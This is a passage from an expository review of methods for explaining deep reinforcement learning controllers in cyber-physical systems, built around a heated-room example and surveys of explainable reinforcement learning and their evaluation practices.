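# Explaining deep reinforcement learning controllers in cyber-physical systems, and why few studies compare the explanations

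## Controllers, deep reinforcement learning and what an explanation is

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a reward summed over time. Engineers now apply it to physical equipment such as heating systems, power grids and compressors. A neural network may control this equipment well, but it consists of thousands or millions of numerical weights, which an engineer cannot read as she can a conventional control law. Researchers have proposed many methods for explaining neural controllers, but few studies compare these methods with one another. Fewer still compare an explained neural controller with a controller that a person can read directly.

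Heating a room is a simple example of a control problem, here with invented numbers. An electric heater supplies up to 3 kW, the thermostat target is 21 °C, and it is 5 °C outside. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at night and 40 cents from 7 a.m. The room loses 0.1 kW for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and 0.5 kWh of heat raises its temperature by one degree. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) studies a problem of this kind. It compares rule-based, predictive and learned controllers for home heating under constant, dynamic and highly dynamic prices, and scores them on electricity cost and discomfort.

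### The feedback loop

The room, its temperature sensor, the heater and the software between them form a small cyber-physical system. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes such a system as "an orchestration of computers and physical systems", in which embedded computers monitor and control physical processes, usually through feedback loops. His examples include heating and ventilation, aircraft, power distribution and traffic control. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term around 2006, but Lee traces the idea to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics and wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically.

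The control loop works the same way in any plant. In a heated room, for example, a sensor measures the temperature, and the controller, which is the rule that turns the measured state into an action, computes a heater power. The heater delivers that power, and the room warms or cools. Fifteen minutes later, the sensor takes a new reading, which the earlier action has influenced. A poor action therefore worsens performance immediately and also changes the later states to which the controller must respond. A controller's closed-loop performance is the result of running it in this loop.

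### A control law that fits on one line

Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, call proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control by far the most common way of using feedback in engineering. They cite a 2002 survey by Desborough and Miller, who looked at more than 11,000 controllers in oil refineries, chemical plants and paper mills and found that 97% of the regulatory ones used PID. Åström and Hägglund (2019) put the number of control loops installed each year, as an educated guess, in the billions. The law starts from the error e, the target minus the measurement, and adds three terms:

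u(t) = kₚ · e(t) + kᵢ · ∫ e(τ) dτ + k_d · de/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term to the error's rate of change, which amounts to extrapolating the error linearly a short way ahead. Most installations omit the derivative term. In a survey of controllers for more than a hundred boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, which Åström and Murray also cite, 94.4% had only the proportional and integral terms, a form called the PI law.

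For the room, let kₚ be 0.8 kW per degree and kᵢ be 0.4 kW per degree-hour. At six in the morning the room is at 20 °C, so the error is 1 degree, and the error accumulated since the heater came on is 3 degree-hours. The law gives

u = 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.0 kW.

The room is losing 1.5 kW at that moment, so the remaining 0.5 kW warms it, at first by one degree an hour.

Without the integral term, the room would never reach its target of 21 °C. At that temperature the proportional term is zero but the room still loses 1.6 kW, so the temperature would settle at about 19.2 °C, where the proportional term balances the heat loss. The integral term removes this gap. Suppose the heater power and the error both settle at constant values, and the error is not zero. Then the integral of the error grows without limit and so does the power, which contradicts the assumption that the power is constant.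 The error must therefore be zero in any steady state. Åström and Murray point out that this argument does not require the plant to be linear.

Even for this one-line law, explaining the heater's power can require the room's history as well as its current temperature. Suppose the room has settled at 21 °C, with the integral term supplying the whole 1.6 kW from 4 degree-hours of accumulated error. Someone then opens a window for three hours, and the room stays 2 degrees below target although the heater runs at its limit of 3 kW. The accumulated error rises to 10 degree-hours. Once the window is shut and the room is back at 21 °C, the integral term alone is at least 4 kW, so the heater keeps running at full power although the room is already warm enough. Control engineers call this integral windup and have standard remedies for it.

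The PI law does not include the electricity price, so at six in the morning it would output 2.0 kW even if electricity were about to become four times more expensive.

### Control by planning ahead

Model predictive control accounts for the future by planning ahead and recalculating the plan at every step. It needs an explicit model of the plant. In the model for the room, the temperature in °C changes over a quarter of an hour by half the difference between heater power and heat loss in kilowatts. Heating at two kilowatts therefore takes the room from 20 °C to 20.25 °C. The controller uses this model to predict the results of different sequences of heater powers, which *Towards Machine Learning-based Model Predictive Control for HVAC Control in Multi-Context Buildings* (2025) calls "what-if predictions". It selects the sequence with the lowest total cost that keeps the room within its comfort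 limits, applies only the first action, and plans again when the next measurement arrives. The plan can include heating before the price rises. A kilowatt-hour bought at five o'clock costs 10 cents, and roughly two thirds of its heat is still in the room at seven, when it saves about 25 cents. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more detailed predictive controller for a single simulated zone. It plans 24 hours ahead in 96 steps, using a model of five temperatures joined by six thermal resistances. Fitted to two weeks of operation under an ordinary PI controller, the model reproduced the zone temperature with a root-mean-square error of 0.14 degrees on those weeks and 0.25 degrees on the following two weeks.

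### What reinforcement learning does instead

Reinforcement learning describes the same room as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The states are the situations in which the controller may have to act, here combinations of room temperature, outdoor temperature, price and time of day. The actions are the available heater powers, say 0, 1, 2 or 3 kW. The transitions give the probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. The reward is a number the designer assigns to each step. For the room, it could be the negative of the electricity cost in cents, with 2 more subtracted for each degree below target. At six in the morning, 2 kW for a quarter of an hour costs 5 cents and the room is one degree below target, so the reward is −7.

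The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Air temperature alone does not satisfy this assumption, because a room with warm walls cools more slowly than one with cold walls at the same air temperature. A designer has to decide what to include in the state, and can rarely include everything. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, the learners' observations include the distance of the room temperature from its upper and lower comfort limits, the previous action, and the outdoor temperature and solar radiation over the coming steps. The choice of state also limits later explanations, because no method can attribute an action to a wall temperature that the network never received.

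A policy, written π, is the rule that assigns an action to each state; it is what a control engineer calls the controller. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor looks like a technicality, but it can decide what the controller does. The early heating described above costs 10 cents at five o'clock and saves about 25 cents eight steps later. With γ = 0.99 the saving still counts for 23 cents, and heating early pays. With γ = 0.8 it counts for about 4 cents, and a perfectly trained policy would leave the heater off. An engineer who asked why the room was cold at seven would find the answer in a setting of the training procedure and nowhere in the measurements.

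A policy could be a table with one row for each state. If the designer distinguishes 100 room temperatures, 100 outdoor temperatures, 20 prices and 96 quarter-hours, the table has 19.2 million rows, and training would have to visit most of them many times. The neural network replaces this table. It takes the four numbers as inputs and computes a score for each of the four heater powers, even in states that never came up in training. With two layers of 64 units, it has 4,740 adjustable weights, which begin at random values. Over many simulated days, the training algorithm tries actions, records the rewards and adjusts the weights so that actions with high returns become more likely. Many algorithms train another network to estimate those returns. After training, the network replaces the PI formula or the planning calculation in the loop, while the sensor, heater and room stay the same.

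### White boxes and black boxes

A white-box controller has a form that a person can read and check, such as a short rule list, a small decision tree or a PID law. A black-box controller's form does not show a person why it acts, even if nothing about it is secret. Anyone with access to the file can print all 4,740 weights and repeat the arithmetic, but a heating engineer would find no recognisable reason there for heating at five in the morning.

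The boundary is less firm than the two names suggest. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) splits transparency into three properties that a model can have separately. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp the whole model and work through its calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably converges to a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by these properties, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

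A decision tree with 10,000 nodes could control the room. Each node is a plain test, such as whether the price is above 30 cents, so the tree is decomposable. If the tree is well balanced, any single decision takes about thirteen tests, which a person can follow. But it has some 5,000 end points, so nobody can hold them all in mind or tell by inspection whether the heater ever runs at full power in a warm room. Lipton distinguishes simulatability by the size of the model from simulatability by the computation one decision needs, and this tree has only the second.

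A network with five neurons has the opposite problem. With three inputs it has 26 weights, so a person with a calculator can reproduce any of its actions in a few minutes. An engineer could also plot its output over the full range of temperatures and prices to see what it does, but she could not say what the third neuron stands for. Lipton concludes that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists may be less transparent than compact networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise treats calling trees transparent and deep networks opaque as a convention that persists partly because hardly anyone uses a network of a single neuron.

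The predictive controller is harder to classify than either. Its model, cost function and comfort limits are written in physical units, and an engineer can check each separately. However, no formula gives the heater power directly from the temperature. The controller takes the first action in the best plan, and with four power levels and 96 steps there are about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible plans. Solvers find the best one without listing them all, but a person cannot retrace the calculation by hand. The engineer can still change the price forecast, rerun the calculation and see whether the plan changes. Whether the controller counts as a white box depends on whether she wants to read its aims and assumptions or trace how it chose one action. A study that uses predictive control as its "interpretable" baseline should state which it means.

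An engineer who can read a controller may still not know how the plant will behave under it. Åström and Murray apply proportional control alone to a standard textbook process. As the gain rises from 1 to 5, the remaining error falls from 50% to 17%, but at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. The control law is equally easy to read at all of these gains. The instability comes from the law and the process together, so an engineer needs a model of both to predict it.

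### Two ways to get an explanation

An explanation by design is the controller itself, in a form that a person can follow. The computation of 2.0 kW above is an example, since it shows the action, the two terms that produced it and how much each contributed. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training by a separate method that leaves the network unchanged. One common type is feature attribution, which divides responsibility for an action among the inputs, for example by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Another is distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate the network. Distillation can produce either kind of explanation. If the simpler model replaces the network in the control loop, it is a white-box controller. If it only accompanies the network, it is a post-hoc explanation and may not match what the heater does.

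Post-hoc methods don't require the designer to give up any performance, but nothing ensures that the explanation matches how the controller works. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learns to act by reinforcement and a second learns to put the first model's strategy into words, using explanations from human players. The second model is trained to produce sentences that resemble the players' explanations. As Lipton notes, such sentences may be plausible without faithfully describing the agent's decisions. An explanation by design cannot be unfaithful in this way, though it can be too long to read.

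Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. An operator who finds the heater at full power at 5:40 wants a local explanation, which gives the reason for one action. An engineer who must approve the controller before winter needs a global explanation of the policy, which covers the conditions under which it heats ahead of a price rise. Local explanations do not simply add up to a global one. Lipton observes that in image recognition, moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map, the picture that marks the inputs with most influence on the output. People also differ in how much time they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, remark that people must understand a decision quickly when it arises during the operation of a plant, whereas a scientist may spend hours on a model.

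They also doubt that every system needs explaining. Aircraft collision avoidance works without explanations because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the solutions in use. They think explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. The reward for the heated room, for example, leaves out wear on the heater and damp in the walls, and it counts a cold hour in an empty room the same as a cold hour in a room where a baby is sleeping. A policy can therefore score well on that reward and still do something its owner would forbid, which an explanation can help the owner notice.

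### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that much of the research relies on the attitude that "you'll know it when you see it" to judge whether an explanation is good. They propose three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or part of it. For the heated room, building engineers would use the explanation to look for faults in a working controller, and the experimenter would count the faults they found. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the explanation should also be compared with one that a human expert has written for the same purpose, which is a demanding baseline. Such experiments give the strongest evidence but cost the most, because experts are few and their time is expensive.

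Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can take part. In forward simulation, a participant receives the explanation and a state, say 19.5 °C at half past five with cheap electricity, and must predict the heater power. The correct answer is what the controller does, even if that is a poor choice. In counterfactual simulation, the participant must say what would have to change for the heater to switch off. In a simpler test, people see two explanations and choose the better one. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that the test should ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether that explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box. Such a test could show the same participants a PI law and an explained neural network and score both on one scale.

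Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces human participants with a formal measure, such as the number of nodes in a tree or how often a distilled model selects the same action as the network. These measures are inexpensive and repeatable, and they suit work on methods that are not yet mature. But they depend on earlier studies with people. A smaller tree, for example, counts as a better explanation only if such studies have shown that trees of this kind help and that smaller ones help more. The measures also have no common unit across different forms of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one would compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples). In the heated room, the PI law has two gains, a small tree for it might have fifteen nodes, and a feature attribution might identify price and outdoor temperature as the inputs that mattered at 5:40.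 Counting parts does not show which of the three an engineer would understand best.

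## What the surveys cover and how many comparisons they found

Few researchers test explanations against one another to find out which work better. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and placed 238 of them directly in the field. Only 55 of those 238, or 23%, compare their explanations with those of another method. The count covers comparisons between explanation methods, so it does not show how often researchers have compared white-box controllers with black-box ones.

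### Surveys from 2020 to 2026

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, believed theirs was the first overview of the field. They searched Google Scholar for papers from 2010 to 2020 and selected thirteen methods according to their text, though their table lists fifteen. They classified the explanations as by design or post hoc, and as local or global. Only three of the methods in the table were readable by design. They inferred that simplifying an existing complex model is easier than building a simple one from the start.

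Two years later, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, collected 92 candidate papers and chose 49 as a representative sample. They grouped the papers by whether the explanation refers to the inputs behind one action, the training experience or reward that shaped the policy, or the policy's behaviour over a long period. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead has four categories, for explanations of the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task.

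Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, searched more systematically, checking titles and abstracts in five databases for "reinforcement learning" together with words such as "explainable", "transparent" or "black box". Screening left 136 studies, and following citations from and to them added 53. Nearly all 189 appeared between 2017 and mid-2022. Bekkemoen excluded studies in which explainability was only a by-product, and Milani and colleagues likewise required authors to name it as a goal.

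*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes methods that identify important inputs, moments or training data from methods that make the policy itself readable. StateMask, for instance, looks for important moments by training a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this hardly changes the final reward. The moments when the network keeps the agent's actions are the important ones. Much of the survey covers large language models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning, and only one short subsection covers readable policies.

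Surveys can classify the same method differently. In Verma and colleagues' PIRL, a neural network learns to drive a simulated racing car, and a search then looks for a readable program that drives as much like the network as possible. Puiutta and Veith class PIRL as readable by design. Milani and colleagues list it among methods that convert a network into a readable form, and Saulières lists it among surrogates, the simpler models that imitate an opaque policy. Either choice is defensible, because the program is derived from a network but can drive the car itself. Any count of white-box controllers therefore depends on whether it includes those distilled from a network.

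| Survey | Year | Scope | Papers | Control of physical plant | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | 2020 | Selected methods, 2010–2020 | 13 methods (15 in their table) | Power grids as motivation; detailed examples from games and toy tasks | Five methods tested for usefulness to, or satisfaction of, lay users |
| Milani and colleagues | 2022 | Single agents, explainability as a stated goal | 49, sampled from 92 | No category | 12 of 49 include user studies; calls for benchmarks |
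| Bekkemoen | 2023 | Peer-reviewed single-agent studies, mostly 2017–2022 | 189, and ten earlier reviews | No category, but lists the task of each study | Records which studies tested users |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2025 | Deep reinforcement learning, including language models | Selected methods | No category | Reviews user studies and fidelity tests |
| Saulières | 2026 | Explanations and readable policies, to 2024 | Over 250, of which 238 directly in the field | No category; scattered cases in heating, power and traffic | 55 of 238 compare methods; 55 of 238 include user studies |

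### How Saulières sorts the field

Saulières started from twelve earlier surveys, including Puiutta and Veith's, a later one by Milani and colleagues, and one on readable policies by Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024), *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. He followed citations from these surveys to further papers and also searched Google Scholar by keyword. He included any paper that proposed or used a method of explanation, however rarely it had been cited. The survey appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, but its cut-off year is 2024, so it leaves out almost two years of work.

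The taxonomy sorts methods by what they explain and how. A method can explain the whole policy, one sequence of actions, or one action. Saulières counts 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences, with some works in more than one group. He suspects that few works explain sequences because the field was influenced by research on classifiers, which make one decision at a time.

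Sequences matter for physical plant because the reason for an action can be something that happened hours earlier. In the heated room, an explanation that covered only the heater running at full power after the window was shut would miss the three hours when the window was open. Ten of the 13 works either compare what happened with an alternative sequence, such as the same evening with the window closed, or look for the steps that most affected the result. The other three make the available actions readable, for instance by stating the preconditions, cost and effects of each.

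Explanations of single actions fall mainly into two groups. The larger, with 54 works, measures the importance of the inputs, and 32 of these use saliency maps. The other, with 31 works, explains an action by its expected outcomes. One method in that group, reward decomposition, suits controllers whose reward already adds up several costs. As Milani and colleagues describe it, the designer splits the reward into named parts before training, and the expected return Q of action a in state s splits in the same way:

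Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

For the heated room, the parts could be electricity and discomfort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heating now has an expected return of −70 (−62 for electricity and −8 for discomfort), while waiting has −80 (−60 for electricity and −20 for discomfort). The controller heats because it gains 12 points on discomfort and loses only 2 on electricity. An engineer who thinks discomfort counts for too much can see where to intervene. However, she cannot get this explanation if the controller's designer did not separate the two parts before training.

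At the level of the whole policy, half of the works, 88 of 176, produce a policy in readable form. The others summarise behaviour through selected examples (29 works), make the states, rewards or transitions readable (49), or display the policy's behaviour in charts and interactive tools (10). Saulières divides the 88 readable policies into those learned directly and surrogates:

| Form of the policy | Readable by design | Surrogate |
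|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of subtasks | 20 | – |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |
| Total given by Saulières | 54 | 34 (the rows add to 35) |

Saulières concludes from these counts that directly readable policies predominate, whereas Puiutta and Veith found the opposite in a much smaller selection. But the 54 works include many policies that an engineer could not read in full. The largest group, with 20 works, consists of hierarchical policies, which divide a task into subtasks. Even when the top level is a readable plan, neural networks may still carry out each step, and only 12 of the 20 works aim at interpretability. Four of the ten tree papers do not aim at it either, and one of these four uses ensembles of trees. Excluding the hierarchical policies and those four papers leaves 30 works, some of which are also doubtful.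 One of them represents the policy with so many logical clauses that it is hard to read. Under a strict definition of a white-box controller, then, policies readable by design are no more common in the survey than surrogates.

### What the 55 comparisons measure

Saulières counts a paper among the 55 if it compares its method with other explainable reinforcement learning methods "in terms of explainability", but doesn't break the total down by task, measure or number of rival methods. A paper whose method beats one weak alternative therefore counts as much as one that tests ten methods on several tasks.

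One of the comparisons Saulières describes is a user study by Pierson and colleagues. It includes HIGHLIGHTS, a method that summarises a policy by showing short recordings of its behaviour around important states. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst available action:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

On a mild night with constant prices, the state of the heated room would have low importance, since the choice of heater power matters little. Its importance would be high just before a price rise on a cold morning, and HIGHLIGHTS would show what the controller does then. Milani and colleagues object that such summaries pick out extreme situations without showing how they fit together. Pierson and colleagues compared HIGHLIGHTS alone, HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps, graphs of the agent's behaviour, and those graphs with saliency maps. All four are ways of explaining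 an opaque policy, and Saulières does not list a readable controller among the alternatives compared.

Other studies compare methods of one type. Liu and colleagues, whose work Puiutta and Veith describe, trained decision trees with a linear formula at each end point to imitate a neural network. They compared these trees with five other kinds on three simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart, and playing the video game *Flappy Bird*. Their trees matched the network's predictions most closely on the pole task, while another kind did slightly better on the other two. But when the trees chose the actions themselves, Liu and colleagues' trees performed best overall. Puiutta and Veith attribute this to some of the rival trees fitting all parts of the network's training history equally well, including the poor actions it took at the beginning. A surrogate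 can therefore agree closely with the network across many states and still do worse in the states that decide the result.

PIRL compares two driving controllers, a readable program and a neural network. The network drove faster laps, but the program steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks not used in training. Puiutta and Veith also call the program easier to interpret, but they report no measurement of how well people understood it compared with an explained network.

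The figure of 55 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of comparisons between white-box controllers and explained black-box ones, as three possible studies of the heated room show. In the first, an experimenter computes two different feature attributions for the same network and asks which better predicts its actions. This study would belong among the 55, although it involves only one controller. In the second, the experimenter runs a small decision tree and a network through the same winter and compares only electricity bills and cold hours. Saulières's wording would exclude this study because it compares no explanations. In the third, which uses forward simulation, building operators predict the heater power from either the PI law or the network with an attribution. This study would compare the two kinds of controller, but it might not count, because a PI law is not a method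 of explainable reinforcement learning.

Saulières gives the same number, 55 of 238, for papers with a user study. This is a separate count, so the 55 papers need not be the same ones. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of their 49 papers, or 24%, close to Saulières's 23%. Puiutta and Veith found that researchers had tested satisfaction or usefulness with lay users for five of thirteen methods. The three selections differ too much to show a trend, but in the two larger ones about three quarters of the papers contain no user study.

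### Calls for benchmarks

Milani and colleagues make the most specific proposal for improving comparisons. They note that researchers test explanations on anything from toy control problems to games and hospital data, and they propose two types of benchmarks with standard tasks and measures.

A type-based benchmark would compare explanations of the same form, such as decision trees. Milani and colleagues want its simpler tasks to have a known right answer. For example, if the best policy for balancing a pole can be written as a small tree, a good method should find it. An objective-based benchmark would set a goal and accept explanations of any form. It could score them by how well people understand the system and predict its behaviour. Both types would need human participants. Milani and colleagues knew of only one benchmark with a principled procedure for human evaluation, and it covered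 tasks whose rewards are hard to specify, not interpretability.

Only the objective-based type could include a PI law, a decision tree and an explained network in the same comparison. Researchers would still have to measure how well each controller runs the plant, since a heater that never switches on is perfectly predictable but provides no heat.

Saulières repeats the call for comparisons and also calls for common measures. He mentions XRL-Bench, a benchmark for feature attribution by Xiong and colleagues, which is type-based in the sense of Milani and colleagues. He also describes four measures by Rosenfeld. The first is the difference in performance between an opaque model and its surrogate, which bears directly on the choice between a readable and an opaque model. The others concern the simplicity of the explanation, the number of inputs it uses and its stability. With these measures,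 an engineer could ask how much performance she would give up for a simpler controller, but she would still need evidence from people that the simpler one is easier to understand.

The surveys also use "fidelity" for different quantities. For the imitation trees that Puiutta and Veith describe, fidelity is how closely a tree's predictions match the network's. Cheng and colleagues describe a test that removes the inputs or moments an explanation marks as critical and measures how far the agent's performance falls. Removing the unmarked ones should make little difference. The agreement test suits surrogates because they make their own predictions. Attributions only rank inputs, so the removal test suits them. A benchmark that reported both results as "fidelity" would be comparing different quantities.

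Bekkemoen supports such work by listing, for each of the 189 studies, the test environment, whether users were involved and whether the code is public. In their conclusion, Puiutta and Veith ask for cooperation with psychology and philosophy and for explanations adapted to the people who receive them, but they do not call for benchmarks.

### Physical plant in the surveys

Other surveys start from the cyber-physical system instead of the learning method. They include Jha's overview of the explainability of cyber-physical systems and a 2024 survey by Hoenig and colleagues of explainable AI for such systems. Learned control is only one use of AI in these systems. Puiutta and Veith describe how AI first supplied an extra input to conventional control systems, for instance by estimating the state of a power grid. Decentralised systems that still followed rules came next, followed by systems whose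 entire behaviour comes from machine learning. Explaining the AI amounts to explaining the controller only in this last type of system.

Puiutta and Veith motivate their survey with the expectation that learned controllers will take on critical infrastructure such as power grids, where they might act alone or with a human operator. But the four methods they present in detail were applied to a racing simulator, a *Minecraft* setting, the strategy game *StarCraft II* and small standard test problems.

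Saulières mentions applications to several kinds of physical system, spread across his categories. Kotevska and colleagues explained a learned heating and air-conditioning controller with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the controller's behaviour around one state. Rizzo and colleagues used attributions based on Shapley values for traffic lights, and K. Zhang and colleagues used them for emergency control of a power system. Ault and colleagues instead learned a readable traffic-signal policy, assuming that people can understand a function that only rises or only falls as an input increases. Most of the experiments with saliency maps use Atari video games. Saliency maps need an image as input, so they don't work for a heating controller that receives four numbers.

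*Towards transparent 6G AI-RAN* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveys explainable deep reinforcement learning in a single engineering field, network slicing, which divides one mobile network into several virtual ones with their own shares of capacity. The controller allocates communication resources, not heat, pressure or electric power. None of the five surveys in the first table is organised around the control of physical plant.

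The surveys' selection rules also tend to exclude conventional controllers. Bekkemoen's search would find an engineering paper about a PI law only if its title or abstract also mentioned reinforcement learning. Model predictive control belongs to planning, which has its own literature on explanation. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat explainable planning, reinforcement learning and robotics as one problem, so that ideas can pass between them. Saulières likewise recommends that reinforcement learning researchers study explainable planning, where many methods answer the question "why this action and not that one?" To explain why it heats at five in the morning, a predictive controller for the heated room could solve its problem again with the heater forced off until six. The difference between the two total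 costs would be the reason.

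## Why explanation of learned controllers trails explanation of classifiers

Researchers developed most explanation methods for classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to a category. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that nobody had extensively studied how these methods help with other models, such as those trained by reinforcement learning. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, found "very few articles" on the subject. They attributed the shortage to delayed rewards, the difficulty of working out which action earned a reward, and training data in which each sample depends on the ones before it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still calls the topic "even less explored" in reinforcement learning.

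### How large the lag is

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the Scopus database, about 77 for each of the 238 papers that Saulières placed in explainable reinforcement learning. The ratio is rough because Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, whereas Saulières also included papers that never use the word "explainable", and because not all of the 18,254 papers concern classifiers. Even if the ratio is wrong by a factor of five, the difference in volume is large. There are also far more classifiers to explain, so the difference does not prove neglect. A fairer measure would divide each count by the number of papers on the underlying models, which neither source does.

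The same preference appears in work on physical plant. *Applications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) and interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Haghighat, MohammadiSavadkoohi and Shafiabady, 2025) reviews 32 papers on smart buildings, covering prediction, energy monitoring, fault detection and optimisation. *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) likewise uses equipment health monitoring as its example of machine learning in industry. A model that predicts demand or detects a worn bearing does not control anything, so explaining it is much like explaining any other predictor.

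One objection to the claim of a lag is that explanations of classifiers are often poorly validated too. Suh and colleagues found 128 papers that tested an explanation with people, or 0.7% of their total, but this is an undercount. They read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", so they missed studies described in other words. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, almost five times as many. The 0.7% is therefore too low to compare fairly with the 23% in Saulières's survey of explainable reinforcement learning. Two smaller reviews that Suh and colleagues cite allow a better comparison. Nauta and colleagues found tests with users in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences, and Wells and Bednarz found them in 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning. On these figures,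 researchers test explanations of learned controllers with people at least as often as other explanations.

The tests are often weak. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the 607 papers lack a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no real information. Some of the studies that Suh and colleagues read only asked participants whether a system was explainable. In reinforcement learning, Dorsch and Moll (2025) found that researchers rarely measure whether an explanation improves people's decisions. Validation is little better in cancer imaging, where a wrong explanation could mislead a doctor. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap* reports that 178 of 371 publications did not validate their explanations at all and only 10 used quantitative measures. The lag is therefore mainly in volume, because engineers have many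 more methods for explaining classifiers than controllers but not much better evidence for choosing among them.

### No label to check against

A classifier learns from examples labeled with the right answer, while a reinforcement learner "does not receive the correct action" (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). When a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and a saliency map highlights the dog, anyone can see that the answer is right and the explanation plausible. But nobody can tell from the room temperature, outdoor temperature, price and time of day that 2 kW is the right action. If the explanation of that action looks strange, the engineer does not know whether the explanation or the controller is at fault.

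But a label gives only the right answer, while an explanation is supposed to give the model's reason for its answer. For example, a classifier may recognise dogs by their leads. A faithful saliency map would then highlight the lead, and a map that highlighted the dog would be wrong even if it looked sensible. Datasets for classifiers seldom include the right explanations. Saulières describes a proposal by Amiri and colleagues to generate them artificially, so that researchers can compare them with LIME's output.

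Anyone can also check what a controller does next. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes two tests that need no labels. In the first, a form of forward simulation, participants predict the agent's next action, and in the second they infer its goal. The explanation must not reveal the answer, so the first test cannot be used for explanations that mention the next action. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) also tests whether users can identify the goal, and *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) measures how much explanations help in repairing faulty agents.

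Written explanations are harder to score because a sentence can be vague enough to fit almost any action. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) therefore convert a language model's sentences into explicit rules before evaluating them. An evaluator can apply a rule to a recorded state and check whether it gives the controller's action.

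The missing label thus deprives researchers only of a quick visual check, which was never a reliable test of an explanation. The number of actions to explain may be a greater obstacle. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation* notes that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a researcher who explained each one would have hundreds of explanations to read. The controller of the heated room takes 96 actions a day.

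### A reason two hours away

Dazeley and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, argue that explaining reinforcement learning differs from explaining other models because of time. To explain an action, one has to predict both the agent's later behaviour and how its surroundings will respond. Krajna and colleagues similarly distinguish reactive explanations, which refer to the present, from proactive ones, which refer to consequences. If a car stops, the reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared, and the proactive explanation is that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. People can infer the second from the first because they know what happens when a car doesn't stop for a pedestrian, but they may not be able to infer the consequences of a heating controller's actions in the same way.

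Suppose it is five in the morning and the heated room is already at its target of 21 °C. As before, it is 5 °C outside and the electricity price will rise from 10 to 40 cents per kilowatt-hour at seven. The neural network sets the heater to 2 kW and keeps it there until seven. An operator who looks only at the room temperature would think this is a fault, because the room was already at its target and the heater is making it too warm.

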